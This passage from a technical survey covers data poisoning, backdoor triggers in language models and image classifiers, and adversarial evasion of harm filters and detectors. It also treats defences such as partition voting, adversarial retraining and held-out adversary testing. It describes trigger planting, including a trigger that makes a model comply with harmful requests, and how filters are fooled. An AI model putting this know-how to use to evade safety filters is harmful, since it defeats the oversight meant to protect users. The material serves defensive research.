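Newsome and colleagues modelled the effect on a million vulnerable machines, with Polygraph monitoring 1,000 of the internet's roughly 4.3 billion addresses. The worm tries addresses at random, so in the time it takes to hit one monitored address, it reaches about one in 1,000 of the vulnerable machines. If the filter stops nothing until it has seen s samples, the share of machines infected by then is about

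1 − 0.999^s.

The researchers assumed Polygraph would need five samples to recognise a worm that only disguised itself. By then the worm would have infected 4,990 machines, or 0.5%. If the worm also included 400 useless strings and dropped them one at a time, the filter would miss every copy until it had seen 400 samples, and the worm would have infected 330,000 machines, or 33%. These estimates favour the defenders, because they assume every update to the filter reached all the machines instantly.

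The same experiment suggests how gradual drift works. Each new version of the worm differs from the last by a single string, and each update to the filter is correct for the samples collected so far. Polygraph eventually reached the right answer because it kept its old samples. Newsome and colleagues point out that if it had learned only from the newest samples, the adversary could have kept it from ever reaching that answer.

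Another version of Polygraph weighted each string by how much more often it appeared in worm traffic than in normal traffic. Its threshold depended on the scores of normal traffic, so useless strings that were absent from normal traffic did not fool it. An adversary could still defeat it with strings that occurred together in a small share of normal traffic. The filter then had to either reject that legitimate traffic or accept every copy of the worm, and further samples did not help. A spammer might get a similar result by borrowing the wording of job offers, since few people would want a spam filter to reject those. Comparing the samples with an old collection of normal traffic was not a complete defense, because a patient adversary could have planted the strings there in advance.

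Newsome and colleagues suggested defending with learning methods that have a proven limit on the number of mistakes, and with malicious samples from a source the adversary does not control. They also recommended running the vulnerable program and recording which bytes let the worm in. This last approach is the most convincing because it checks the target property directly and ignores anything that has no effect on it. It is hard to apply to harm filters, though, because we can observe whether a server gets infected but have no comparable test for which words make a request harmful.

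### Generators that pass on a trigger

A developer who makes every example in-house usually still relies on someone else's generator. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a compromised image generator could pass a trigger to classifiers trained on its output. They trained generators on ordinary pictures but added a faint pattern to those in one class. When asked for that class by its usual name, the generators often reproduced the pattern. The researchers then trained classifiers on equal numbers of real and generated pictures.

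The table shows how often a classifier assigned a picture from another class to the marked class when the pattern was added. For comparison, the researchers also planted marked pictures directly in a classifier's training set. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. SIG and LC are simple patterns, while the others depend on finer detail.

| Pattern | Planted directly, whole class marked | Through a generator, whole class marked | Planted directly, half the class marked | Through a generator, half the class marked |
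|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 96.8% | 99.6% | 91.4% | 76.3% |
| LC | 67.3% | 72.2% | 36.2% | 14.1% |
| Narcissus | 98.8% | 63.3% | 97.9% | 58.6% |
| COMBAT | 97.7% | 75.0% | 93.3% | 63.5% |

Every generated picture matched its label, so a label audit would have found nothing wrong. An ordinary accuracy test would also have missed the problem, because the compromised classifiers were right on at least 94.1% of unmarked pictures, compared with 93.8% for a classifier trained only on clean, real pictures.

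The attack succeeded less often on larger pictures, at rates of 66.8% for SIG and 51.6% for a variant of COMBAT. Training a generator for larger pictures from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Lu and colleagues also adapted an existing one, Stable Diffusion. COMBAT's success rate was 2.5% with ordinary methods and rose to 46.5% after they changed the pattern and the training procedure. These tests used a somewhat stronger pattern than the one the generator had learned from. The researchers also controlled the generator's training and marked at least half of a class, so the results apply better to a dishonest supplier than to an outsider who slips in a few files.

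An outsider may still be able to compromise part of a generator. In *Losing Control* (2025), Lapid and Dubin of the security company DeepKeep altered some of the training examples for an add-on that lets users guide an image generator with an outline. With ten altered examples in 1,000, a logo in the user's input made the generator produce the adversary's choice of picture 90% to 91% of the time on one collection of images. On a collection of faces, the rate was 64% with one version of Stable Diffusion and 98% with another. Each test set had only 100 images, and planting more examples did not always increase the rate.

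A generator can also mislead a classifier without a trigger. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) describes an attack that changes how often two features occur together but not how often each occurs. Suppose a generator learns from 1,000 requests, of which half are harmless and half are polite. If the two features are unrelated, each of the four combinations has 250 requests. An adversary alters the set so that 350 requests are harmless and polite, 350 are harmful and rude, and 150 fall into each of the other combinations. Half are still harmless and half are still polite, but a classifier could guess the label correctly 70% of the time from politeness alone.

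If the two features were unrelated at first, the correlation after the attack is

δ ÷ √(u(1 − u)v(1 − v)),

where u and v are the shares of items with each feature and δ is the amount added to the share that has both. In the example δ is 0.1, and the correlation is 0.4. Mohus and colleagues report that two image generators learned such associations from altered collections of face and recipe pictures, with no apparent loss of image quality. They warn that classifiers trained on the output could inherit the association.

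Checking how common each feature is would not reveal this attack. A developer could check every pair of features, but 100 features make 4,950 pairs. Comparing each feature with the label takes only 100 comparisons and would reveal the association between politeness and harmlessness. This method would miss a feature the developer did not list, or one that predicts the label only in combination with another.

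### A few hundred documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that, for simple triggers, planted examples mostly keep their effect as the training set grows. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using proportionally more text for the larger models. The planted documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

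At every model size, 250 documents were enough, while 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

In another experiment, closer to a harm filter, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests, but included examples in which the model complied when the request contained a trigger. Increasing the harmless part of the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how often the trigger worked. The model still refused requests without the trigger, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

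A likely explanation is that clean examples don't contain the trigger, so they give the model no evidence against it. This also explains how such tiny shares can be compatible with Kearns and Li's limit of several per cent, which applies to mistakes on ordinary items. A model that misbehaves only after a rare phrase makes almost no mistakes on those items.

Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching trigger. They did not test whether triggers planted in a model's first stage of training would survive the safety training that normally follows, and they call the earlier evidence on this inconclusive. The largest models they trained were small by commercial standards.

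A careful enough inspector might find traces of all these attacks in the data, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported a case in which there may be nothing recognisable to find. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told one language model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, trained only on those sequences, sometimes began to express a love of cats. Cloud and colleagues found this reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also showed it in a small open model from the Qwen family. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) showed it in a small Gemma model.

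*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that adds a small set of new weights and trains only those. If this is right, developers may be able to avoid the effect by training all of a model's weights. The explanation is hard to check for OpenAI's models because the company doesn't disclose the details of its fine-tuning service. A fondness for cats is also very different from a tendency to accept particular items, and these experiments don't show that a classifier would pick up such a tendency.

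### Records, several generators and filters

The most basic precaution is to record where each example came from, including the generator, its version, the prompt and any source text. These records do not detect poisoning, but they let the developer remove everything from a source later found to be compromised and retrain, instead of discarding the whole set. Paraphrases and translations need a link to their original, because one planted request may have become several examples.

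Using several unrelated generators limits how much any one supplier controls, but simply mixing their output is weak protection against a trigger. When Lu and colleagues planted marked pictures directly, halving the number reduced the success rate from 96.8% to 91.4% for SIG and hardly changed it for Narcissus. Souly and colleagues' results also suggest that dilution does little. Comparing the generators' output is more useful. If one generator puts a faint pattern on every golf ball and the others do not, the developer has a reason to investigate. But generators that learned from the same poisoned data might all show the pattern, and the developer would then see no difference between them.

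Developers can also filter out suspicious examples before training. Mohus and colleagues list several methods, including removing examples that make the classifier less accurate and looking for outliers or examples that produce unusual activations. The first method can catch wrong labels but would probably miss a trigger, which has little effect on accuracy. A search for outliers may fail if a compromised generator marks every picture in a class, because the marked pictures are then typical of that class. Mohus and colleagues conclude that no existing defence is equipped to deal with altered associations.

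Developers can also inspect the finished classifier, but Lu and colleagues had little success with two well-known methods. One removes the neurons that are least active on clean pictures, but no amount of removal disabled the trigger while preserving accuracy. The other tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class and flags the classifier if one stands out, but none did. Souly and colleagues note that developers do have the advantage of moving second, since the adversary has to commit to the planted examples before the developer decides how to inspect them.

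### Dividing the training set and taking a vote

All these precautions depend on the developer noticing something. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, offer a guarantee that holds whatever the planted examples contain, as long as there are few enough of them. The developer divides the training set into non-overlapping parts, trains a separate classifier on each and takes a majority vote. A planted example goes into only one part, so it can change only one vote.

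Suppose there are 100 parts and the classifiers vote 80 to 20 to reject an item. At worst, each planted example turns one vote to reject into a vote to accept, which narrows the gap by two. After 29 planted examples, the vote is 51 to 49 and the filter still rejects the item. A thirtieth could produce a tie. In general, a verdict with n₁ votes for it and n₂ against can withstand

(n₁ − n₂ − t) ÷ 2

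planted examples, rounded down, where t is 1 if a tie would reverse the verdict and 0 if it would not. In the example, this is 29 if ties count as acceptance and 30 if they count as rejection. A developer who is mainly worried about false accepts should therefore treat ties as rejections.

Deleting an example counts as one change, just as planting one does. Altering an example counts as two, because the new version may belong in a different part. A limit of 29 planted examples therefore allows only 14 altered ones.

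The argument also works in reverse. A developer who sees a vote of 80 to 20, and is confident that the adversary planted at most 29 examples, can conclude that the clean training set would have given the same verdict. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that this also protects against hidden triggers that would not have fooled classifiers trained on clean data.

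The guarantee has two conditions. First, which part an example goes into must depend only on the example itself. If the developer assigned examples to parts in rotation, one planted example could move all the later ones to different parts. Second, training must be repeatable, so that the same part always produces the same classifier.

This method lowers accuracy because each classifier learns from a small fraction of the examples. Less accurate classifiers also disagree more often, which weakens the guarantee. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the verdict for at least half of the test images against more than 500 planted examples. The figure was 20 for traffic signs and only nine for CIFAR-10. They did better against an adversary who can change labels but not images, because every classifier can then learn from all the images without their labels.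 This version withstood more than 600 changed labels for at least half of the digits. Its overall accuracy stayed above 93%, which is still substantially lower than the more than 99% that ordinary neural networks reach on this task.

Suppose a developer with 100,000 examples wants protection against 250 planted ones, the number that was enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. If a tie would reverse the verdict, the developer must split the examples into 501 parts even when the classifiers vote unanimously. When they vote 80% to 20%, it takes 835 parts, which leaves each classifier about 120 examples to learn from. That might be enough to recognize handwritten digits, but it is unlikely to be enough to learn the rules of a harm filter.

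*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several of the classifiers. A much larger improvement may not be possible. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) about the limits of any defence is true, and each classifier makes the most efficient use of its examples, dividing the data and voting already comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection.

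A compromised generator might supply thousands of examples, enough to affect every part. To prevent this, the developer could put all of each generator's output into a single part, so that each generator controls only one vote. By the same formula, a vote of 8 to 2 among ten such classifiers would withstand two compromised generators. But each classifier would then learn the patterns of a single generator, and the fake-figure detectors that Hu and colleagues trained on one generator's output missed more than half of the other generator's fakes. Poisoning can also affect every vote if the developer fine-tunes all ten classifiers from the same poisoned language model.

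## Retraining on the examples that got through

Developers add hostile examples to their own training sets on purpose, whereas an adversary who poisons a training set adds them without the developer's knowledge. Developers look for items that the classifier wrongly accepts, ask someone to confirm that each one lacks the target property, and add the confirmed items to the training set with the correct label. Then they retrain the classifier and repeat the search.

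This loop can repair gaps that nobody foresaw when writing the first examples. It also counters shortcuts. If a harm filter has learned to accept anything polite, people trying to fool it will soon notice and submit polite requests for dangerous instructions. Once the training set contains enough of those, politeness no longer predicts the label. But the loop can't repair mistakes that nobody finds, and some classifiers are too weak to learn from the ones people find.

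Developers often judge progress by how frequently the searchers still succeed, which can be misleading. Suppose that method k accounts for a share s_k of real attackers' attempts, and that a share r_k of those attempts gets through. The attackers' overall success rate is

Σ s_k × r_k,

where the sum runs over all the methods. Say that every method works 40% of the time, and that the searchers know only one method, which makes up a tenth of real attempts. Retraining cuts that method's success rate to 4% and leaves the others alone. The searchers see a tenfold improvement, but the overall rate has fallen only from 40% to 36.4%. (The figures are invented.) The searchers may also succeed less often because they are tired, or because the classifier has learned to recognise their style, which is just another tell.

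### Does the gain reach ordinary items?

The best-controlled evidence on this question comes from three studies of language inference and reading comprehension (answering a question by picking out words from a passage). They compared training examples people wrote to fool a model with examples people wrote in the ordinary way.

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, hired crowd workers to write questions that a model would get wrong. Each worker kept trying until the model failed, and the researchers kept only the questions it got wrong. They collected 10,000 training questions this way against each of three models: BiDAF, an older neural network, and BERT and RoBERTa, two stronger language models. For comparison, they took 10,000 ordinary questions about the same passages from SQuAD, a standard dataset. The table shows RoBERTa's F1 scores after training on each set. F1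 here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Training questions | F1 on ordinary questions | F1 on questions that had beaten RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8 | 22.1 |
| Had beaten BiDAF | 80.0 | 39.9 |
| Had beaten BERT | 75.1 | 38.8 |
| Had beaten RoBERTa | 72.1 | 41.0 |

Training on any of the three adversarial sets nearly doubled the score on hard questions, even when workers had written the set against the much weaker BiDAF. A developer who later switches to a better model can therefore still use the examples that fooled the old one. But the stronger the model that workers wrote against, the worse RoBERTa did on ordinary questions.

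Bartolo and colleagues suggest that workers facing a stronger model had to write questions less like ordinary ones. Worse labels may also have contributed. New readers could answer about 88% of the questions that had beaten BiDAF but 83% of those that had beaten RoBERTa. The researchers checked the test sets for unanswerable questions and removed those they found, but did not check the training sets in the same way.

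The loss disappeared when the training set combined the hard questions with all of SQuAD, instead of containing the hard questions alone. RoBERTa then scored 86.5 on ordinary questions, compared with 86.3 after training on SQuAD alone, and its score on questions that RoBERTa had previously answered wrongly rose from 26.7 to 45.9.

In the same study, Bartolo and colleagues chose questions for each of the three models that the model had answered wrong, so its starting score on them was zero. When they retrained the models on the same data from a different random start, the new copies answered between 12% and 19% of those questions exactly right. A developer who retrains a classifier on new examples and sees it catch 15% of its old failures may therefore be seeing the effect of a new random start. The fair comparison is with a classifier retrained without the new examples.

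After training on questions it had answered incorrectly, BiDAF itself scored only 11.6 on new questions of the same kind, compared with 15.7 after training on ordinary questions.

### Trying to fool the model and succeeding

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) assigned workers to three groups at random, because workers who choose to write trick questions may differ from those who don't. Two groups tried to fool models, one BERT and the other ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model present. All three groups saw the same passages and received the same base pay, with a bonus for each question that fooled a model.

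Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on the hard test sets from *Beat the AI*. RoBERTa, for example, got 6 to 10 percentage points more answers exactly right after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on ordinary ones. On 12 collections from other sources, however, models trained on the ordinary questions usually did better. BERT did significantly better with ordinary training questions on nine of the 12, and by more than ten points on six of those. One exception was DROP, a collection whose own developers had used a model in the loop.

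Kaushik and colleagues also separated the effect of trying to fool the model from the effect of succeeding. For each passage, they took the questions that had fooled BERT and, for comparison, drew the same number at random from everything the same group had written. RoBERTa answered 60.0% of SQuAD questions exactly right after training on the successful questions alone, 65.4% after training on the random selection, and 66.4% after training on ordinary questions. In this case, most of the loss came from leaving out the failed attempts.

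The reason seems to be that successful questions cluster where the model is weak. BERT was probably good with dates, so workers had little to gain from asking about them. Only 50 of the successful questions in the validation set began with "when", compared with 148 of the ordinary ones. For a harm filter, this is a reason to keep the attacks that the filter caught. They are correctly labelled harmful requests, and the developer has already paid for them.

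### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that earlier studies had stopped too soon. They ran 20 rounds in which crowd workers wrote sentences that did or did not follow from one of ten paragraphs. One group worked without a model, a second worked against a model that never changed, and a third worked against one that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 sentences a round. Other workers labelled the sentences without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers kept each sentence if enough of these workers agreed on its label, whether or not it had fooled the model.

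The test set came from different people. Three of the paper's authors wrote 680 items, and five invited researchers, who had published on language inference and misleading correlations, wrote another 320. None of them wrote against a model. The items covered the ten paragraphs and the two labels equally. Crowd workers then gave each item 15 labels, and the researchers dropped 21 items on which nine or fewer were right. People labelling the remaining items were right 93.2% of the time.

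The ordinary sentences gave the best results for the first four rounds and then stopped helping much. By the end, the model trained on sentences from the third group was right 84.4% of the time. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary sentences, which implies that the ordinary-sentence model was right about 79% of the time. The labels of the adversarial sentences were also harder to guess without the paragraph. A classifier that saw only the sentence guessed 69.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.4% for the ordinary sentences.

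The crowd workers did not write these test items, but the items were based on the same paragraphs the workers had used. On two established test sets based on other texts, all three methods did about equally well, and none did better than the model that Wallace and colleagues had started from.

| | Bartolo and colleagues | Kaushik and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | One for each of three models | One for each of two models | 20 |
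| Adversarial examples kept | Only successes | Successes, or a random selection | Successes and failures |
| Training examples per passage | About 4 | 3 to 4 | About 700 |
| Hard test items | Better | Usually better | Better, on a mixture of hard and ordinary items |
| Ordinary test items | Worse, unless mixed with ordinary training data | Worse on most outside collections | Better on the same paragraphs, no gain on two outside collections |

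The number of rounds can't fully explain the different results, because writing examples against a model that never changed also produced better training data than writing them with no model, and 20 rounds against an unchanging model amount to one long round. The amount of data on each passage may matter more. Wallace and colleagues also kept the failed attempts and started with a model already trained on large collections of ordinary examples. Kaushik and colleagues tested the effect of the failed attempts separately, but none of the three studies separated the number of rounds from the amount of data on each passage.

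The results conflict less than they seem to, because where both studies tested on outside collections, Kaushik and colleagues mostly found losses and Wallace and colleagues found no gain. A developer can reasonably expect the loop to help with the subjects the searchers covered thoroughly, as long as ordinary examples stay in the training set.

### Redwood's injury filter

A harm filter needs more than good average performance, because one false accept may be enough to do damage. In a project of the research organisation Redwood Research, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tried to train a filter until nobody could find a failure (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022). A language model continued fan-fiction stories by one sentence, and the filter had to reject any sentence that introduced a new injury or made an existing one worse. Injuries were an arbitrary choice, but contractors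 can recognise them without special training.

The team first trained a baseline filter on 166,210 labelled examples. Contractors then wrote 1,492 examples by hand to get past it, and GPT-3 reworded these into 12,514 more. Finally, the contractors produced another 4,904 examples using a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the filter's score and offered replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score. People labelled the examples from all three attacks.

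The baseline was already very reliable on ordinary stories. About 2.4% of the generator's sentences contained an injury before filtering, and an estimated 0.003%, or about one in 33,000, did afterward. That estimate rests on only two missed injuries among 2,447, and its 95% interval runs from zero to 0.007%. The threshold was extremely strict, so the filter rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences. This hardly mattered for stories, because the generator could try again, but it would be intolerable in a filter on users' requests.

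Adversarial training made no measurable difference to this figure. The final filter again missed two of the 2,447 injuries, and its estimated failure rate was 0.002%. It did become harder to attack, as measured in the later conference version by Ziegler and colleagues:

| Average time to find a failure | Baseline filter | Final filter |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

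Doubling the effort required is a real gain, but a contractor could still beat the final filter in less than an hour. Someone sampling filtered sentences from ordinary stories at random might have to read tens of thousands to find one failure, whereas someone looking for one on purpose needed only 13 minutes before the team made the search harder.

The final filter caught most of the examples that had beaten earlier versions. Examples that beat the final filter also beat the earlier versions nearly as often, which suggests that most of its remaining weaknesses were old ones the search had missed rather than new ones created by retraining.

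Later that year, Ziegler, writing as dmz, gave a more cautious account in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). He wrote that the project had fallen well short of its aim and that the team's first announcement had been too positive. He suspected that much of the measured gain came from the filter recognising signs of the contractors' rewriting, without improving elsewhere. The filter had also failed to learn much from the rewrites. At a threshold of 50%, it accepted more than 99% of the rewrites in the validation set, although about two thirds of them contained an injury. Ziegler thought that the 304-million-parameter model was too small to learn much from so few examples.

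Most of the contractors' examples were borderline, because the easiest way to lower the score was to make the injury vague. But the filter still missed some blatant injuries. After the paper came out, a colleague took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the filter gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury.

Ziegler recommended rewarding contractors for the most blatant failures they could find and retraining after each of many small batches. The team had updated the filter only once while collecting the last set of attacks, so contractors could keep using the same simple tactics. He did not regard the disappointing result as evidence that the method can't work, since choices like these may explain it.

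### Adding only one kind of example

The Redwood team trained on all the labelled attacks, including many that turned out to contain no injury. If retraining adds only confirmed failures, every new example is labelled "reject", and the classifier can fit them all by rejecting more inputs of every kind.

*Classifiers Under Attack*, a slide presentation by Evans (2016), gives an extreme example. It compares Hidost, a classifier meant to accept harmless PDF files and reject malicious ones, with two versions retrained on malicious files that had got past the original.

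| | Original | Retrained without new harmless files | Retrained with new harmless files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the test set | 99.83% | 99.83% | 99.83% |
| Malicious files missed, out of 250 not used in training | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmless files rejected | 0.0% | 77% | 0.0% |
| Success rate of new attacks | 100% | 49% | 100% |

These figures are preliminary. According to the slide, the approach "(Probably) Doesn't Work" and more experiments were in progress. If the figures hold, retraining on malicious files alone halved the attacks' success rate, but a classifier that rejects 77% of harmless files would stop many attacks without having learned anything about what makes a file malicious. Adding harmless files fixed the false rejections but left the classifier as easy to attack as before. Accuracy on the ordinary test set was the same in all three columns, so a developer who checked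 only that would have missed both problems.

Harm filters can go wrong in the same way, as HaloGuard's developers found after translating only the harmful requests in their training data. A sensible precaution is to add an acceptable example with similar wording for every false accept, and to measure false rejects after each round on acceptable items kept out of the loop.

### Letting a model do the searching

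Contractors are slow, so recent loops often use a language model to search for examples that get through. The evidence for these loops varies in how independent it is of the loop itself.

In the reward-model work by Bukharin and colleagues, the adversary that eventually stopped finding successful attacks had also supplied the training examples. Training also remained useful for longer with the repaired reward model, which is better evidence because it measures the repair's effects. But in the experiments with a gold model, that model both labelled the original training data and judged the final answers, so the result was not an independent check on the labels.

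Tamber and colleagues tested on attacks left out of training and found that protection against one kind of attack often did little against another. They also used a separate model to judge the final answers, which is closer to an outside check.

Anthropic's prototype harm filter was trained partly on attacks generated by a model, but the later chemical-weapons version was not, so its results aren't evidence for an automated loop. A program can produce thousands of apparent failures overnight, but each one needs a reliable label. If the labeller is a model that the program can also fool, the classifier will learn the labeller's mistakes.

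### When to stop

Searchers can nearly always find one more failure if they have long enough, so the developer should decide in advance when to stop. Wallace and colleagues stopped at 20 rounds because accuracy on their validation items had begun to level off. This is a good basis for a stopping rule, but the rule should allow for chance. After each round, the developer can train several copies of the classifier from different random starts, some with the new examples and some without, and compare their accuracy on the validation items. If the difference between the two groups is no larger than the differences within a group for two rounds in a row, collecting more examples from the same searchers is probably not worthwhile. The validation items should include ordinary ones, because a classifier could do well on a set of past failures by learning the searchers' habits.

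If a round pushes false rejects above a set limit, the developer should undo it and add acceptable examples before continuing, even if other results improved. Running the loop for too long can also do harm, as Bukharin and colleagues found when they added too many of their adversary's answers. Growing disagreement among the people who label the new failures is another warning sign, because the searchers may be finding gaps in the written rules. The developer then needs to settle what the rules say before training on more such cases.

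Sometimes the search simply comes up empty. How much this means depends on how long the searchers tried. If they need m hours on average to find a failure, and failures turn up at random, the chance of finding none in T hours is

e^(−T/m).

This is about 5% when T is three times m. To claim with 95% confidence that a failure takes more than ten hours to find, the searchers must therefore look for 30 hours without success. At 26 minutes per failure, the rate for Redwood's final filter, a three-hour search would find nothing only about once in a thousand times. The searchers must spend all 30 hours on the same version of the classifier, because retraining restarts the count. The figure applies only to searchers with similar skills, tools and methods.

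## Testing against adversaries kept out of training

In a retraining loop, the same searchers supply both the new training examples and the evidence that the classifier has improved. To measure how well the classifier handles examples from anyone else, the developer needs a held-out adversary, whose examples are used only for testing and never for training or tuning.

The developer first sorts the known adversaries into families that each share a method, so that the classifier's success against one member is good evidence of how it will do against the others. The developer withholds one or more whole families, trains the classifier on the rest, and reports the recall for each withheld family, highlighting the lowest. Then the developer freezes the classifier and lets a new adversary that played no part in training adapt to it.

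### Why withholding items is not enough

Suppose a developer has 1,000 harmful requests in Welsh, trains a filter on 800 of them and tests it on the other 200. A filter that rejects everything in Welsh will catch all 200. Because the test requests use the same method as the training requests, writing in Welsh, the result doesn't measure how the filter would treat the same requests in Basque.

Withholding all of a person's attacks from training gives a better test than withholding individual examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* tested its probes on about 7,000 exchanges, all from people whose attacks had never been in the training data, so a probe could not score well just by recognising one attacker's habits. But two people can use the same method, so, as with withholding individual examples, some of the methods in the test may still have appeared in the training data.

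An attack family also stops being held out if the developer uses it to choose a setting. For the chemical-weapons filter in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the researchers built 5,681 test attacks using methods they had not used to rewrite the training data. They report that the guarded model refused over 95% of these held-out attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. But they had set the filter's thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in a jailbreak dataset that included these attacks, so the test was probably a little easier than a fully separate one.

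Developers are reluctant to leave useful examples out of the final classifier. One compromise is to hold out each family in turn. With five families, the developer trains five classifiers, each without one family, and tests each on the family it lacks, then trains a sixth on all five families. The five results estimate how well this training method handles a new family, but none of them measures the sixth classifier. Testing the sixth on a new family requires one that is never used in training.

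### Reading the results

Suppose a classifier catches 99%, 98%, 97%, 96% and 40% of the items from five withheld families (the figures are invented). The average, 86%, hides how poorly it does against the fifth family. Pooling the items can hide this even more. If the test has 1,000 items from each of the first four families and 100 from the fifth, the classifier catches 96% of all items. An adversary who can choose a method will learn to use the fifth family's, so the catch rate that matters is then 40%.

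If each family has only a few items, the lowest score will be partly due to chance. The developer can check this by testing the classifier on new items from the family that scored lowest.

Sometimes nothing gets through at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is

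1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the classifier catches all 300 test items, 30 from each of ten families, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 1%, but only for further items from those ten families. For the chance that a new family would defeat the classifier, the number of trials is ten and the bound is 26%. A quarter of all families could get through, and a test of ten would have about a one in 20 chance of including none of them. Bringing the bound below 5% would take 59 families, all of them caught.

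Even the 26% figure is valid only if the ten families are a random sample of those adversaries might use. Test families rarely are, because nobody has a complete list to sample from. Developers test the methods they know, and they are more likely to have prepared for those than for unpublished ones. The risk from a new family could therefore be well above 26%.

### Adversaries with the same name

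Sorting adversaries into families is harder than it sounds, as an early experiment at Bosch showed. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) trained detectors to recognise pictures that had been altered very slightly to make an image classifier mislabel them. They used three methods to alter the pictures. Fast changes the picture in one step, Iterative changes it in several smaller steps, and DeepFool looks for the smallest change that will work. Iterative and DeepFool each had two versions, one that measured the largest change to any part of the picture and one that measured the total change.

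The table gives the detectors' accuracy on photographs of ten subjects, half of them altered, so guessing would score 50%.

| Trained on | Fast | Iterative, largest | Iterative, total | DeepFool, total | DeepFool, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 89% | 84% | 66% | 61% | 80% |
| Iterative, largest | 88% | 87% | 74% | 66% | 83% |
| Iterative, total | 63% | 61% | 90% | 78% | 69% |
| DeepFool, total | 84% | 81% | 88% | 85% | 83% |
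| DeepFool, largest | 89% | 89% | 87% | 81% | 91% |

A developer who trained a detector on the "total" version of Iterative and tested it on new pictures altered in the same way would report 90%, but the same detector scored 61% on the other version of Iterative. Protection can also carry over in only one direction. The detector trained on the "total" version of DeepFool scored 84% against Fast, but the one trained on Fast scored 61% against that version of DeepFool.

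The pattern was different on CIFAR-10, the collection of small images. There the two versions of each method did behave like one family, and detectors trained on DeepFool did poorly against the other methods. A developer therefore can't rely on the names of methods or on groups found with different data. The safest way to find the families is to make a table like this one for the classifier in question and group two adversaries together when training on either one protects against the other.

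Metzen and colleagues also tested an adaptive adversary, which had access to both the image classifier and the detector and tried to fool both. At some settings, a detector trained only on fixed attacks did little better than guessing, while the image classifier got fewer than 30% of the pictures right. A detector trained against adaptive adversaries stayed above 70% accuracy at every setting. This is encouraging, but the test used the same kind of adversary as the training.

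### Attacks built without the detector

A real-world adversary often can't examine the detector it wants to fool and has to practise on others. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) is a public test of this situation. It took 4,800 real images and 19,200 from four image generators, and altered each one to mislead seven detectors at once. Three attack methods, each at three strengths, produced 216,000 altered images. A developer can run a new detector on them to measure how well it works against an adversary who has never had access to it.

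The researchers first left out each of the seven detectors in turn and built the attack from the other six. At medium attack strength, the omitted detector's AUROC fell to between 0.02 and 0.36. An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector usually rated a real image as more likely to be fake than an actual fake. This can happen because the researchers altered the real images too. A forger would have no reason to do that, so a forger probably couldn't lower the scores this far.

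They then tested the finished images on nine detectors that the attack had not used. Five came from other research teams. Three of these did moderately worse than on unaltered images. DDD, for example, fell from 0.89 to 0.67 at medium strength. The other two did much worse, with DDA falling from 0.93 to 0.34 and OmniAID from 0.78 to 0.15. The remaining four were simple detectors the researchers had trained themselves, and their scores fell from 0.82–0.89 to 0.65–0.75. Three of the four lost 13% to 15%. Random noise of the same maximum size had lowered the scores of the original seven detectors by 10% to 16% on average, so the attack may have done little more to these three than noise would have.

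Most of the outside detectors held up better than the seven did when each was left out in turn. A likely reason is that the other six usually included detectors similar to the omitted one. Three of the seven relied on CLIP, a widely used vision model. Attacks built on any one of these three cut the AUROC of the other two by at least 78%, but cut that of two detectors with a different kind of network by less than 6%. Leaving out one detector while keeping similar ones is the same mistake as withholding items from a known family, but here it exaggerates the adversary's strength rather than the classifier's.

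Eddoubi and colleagues call the test "necessary, not sufficient". A detector that fails it is very unlikely to withstand a stronger attack, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to an attack designed for it. When an adversary had full access to one of the original seven detectors, that detector's AUROC at medium strength fell to 0.05 or less every time.

### Seven failures left out on purpose

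Outsiders seldom know everything a commercial harm filter was trained on, so they can't tell which failures would be new to it. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own filters. Their benchmark, MOOD, has a restricted training set of 85,164 labelled conversations that leaves out seven known kinds of language model failure, and the test consists of those seven.

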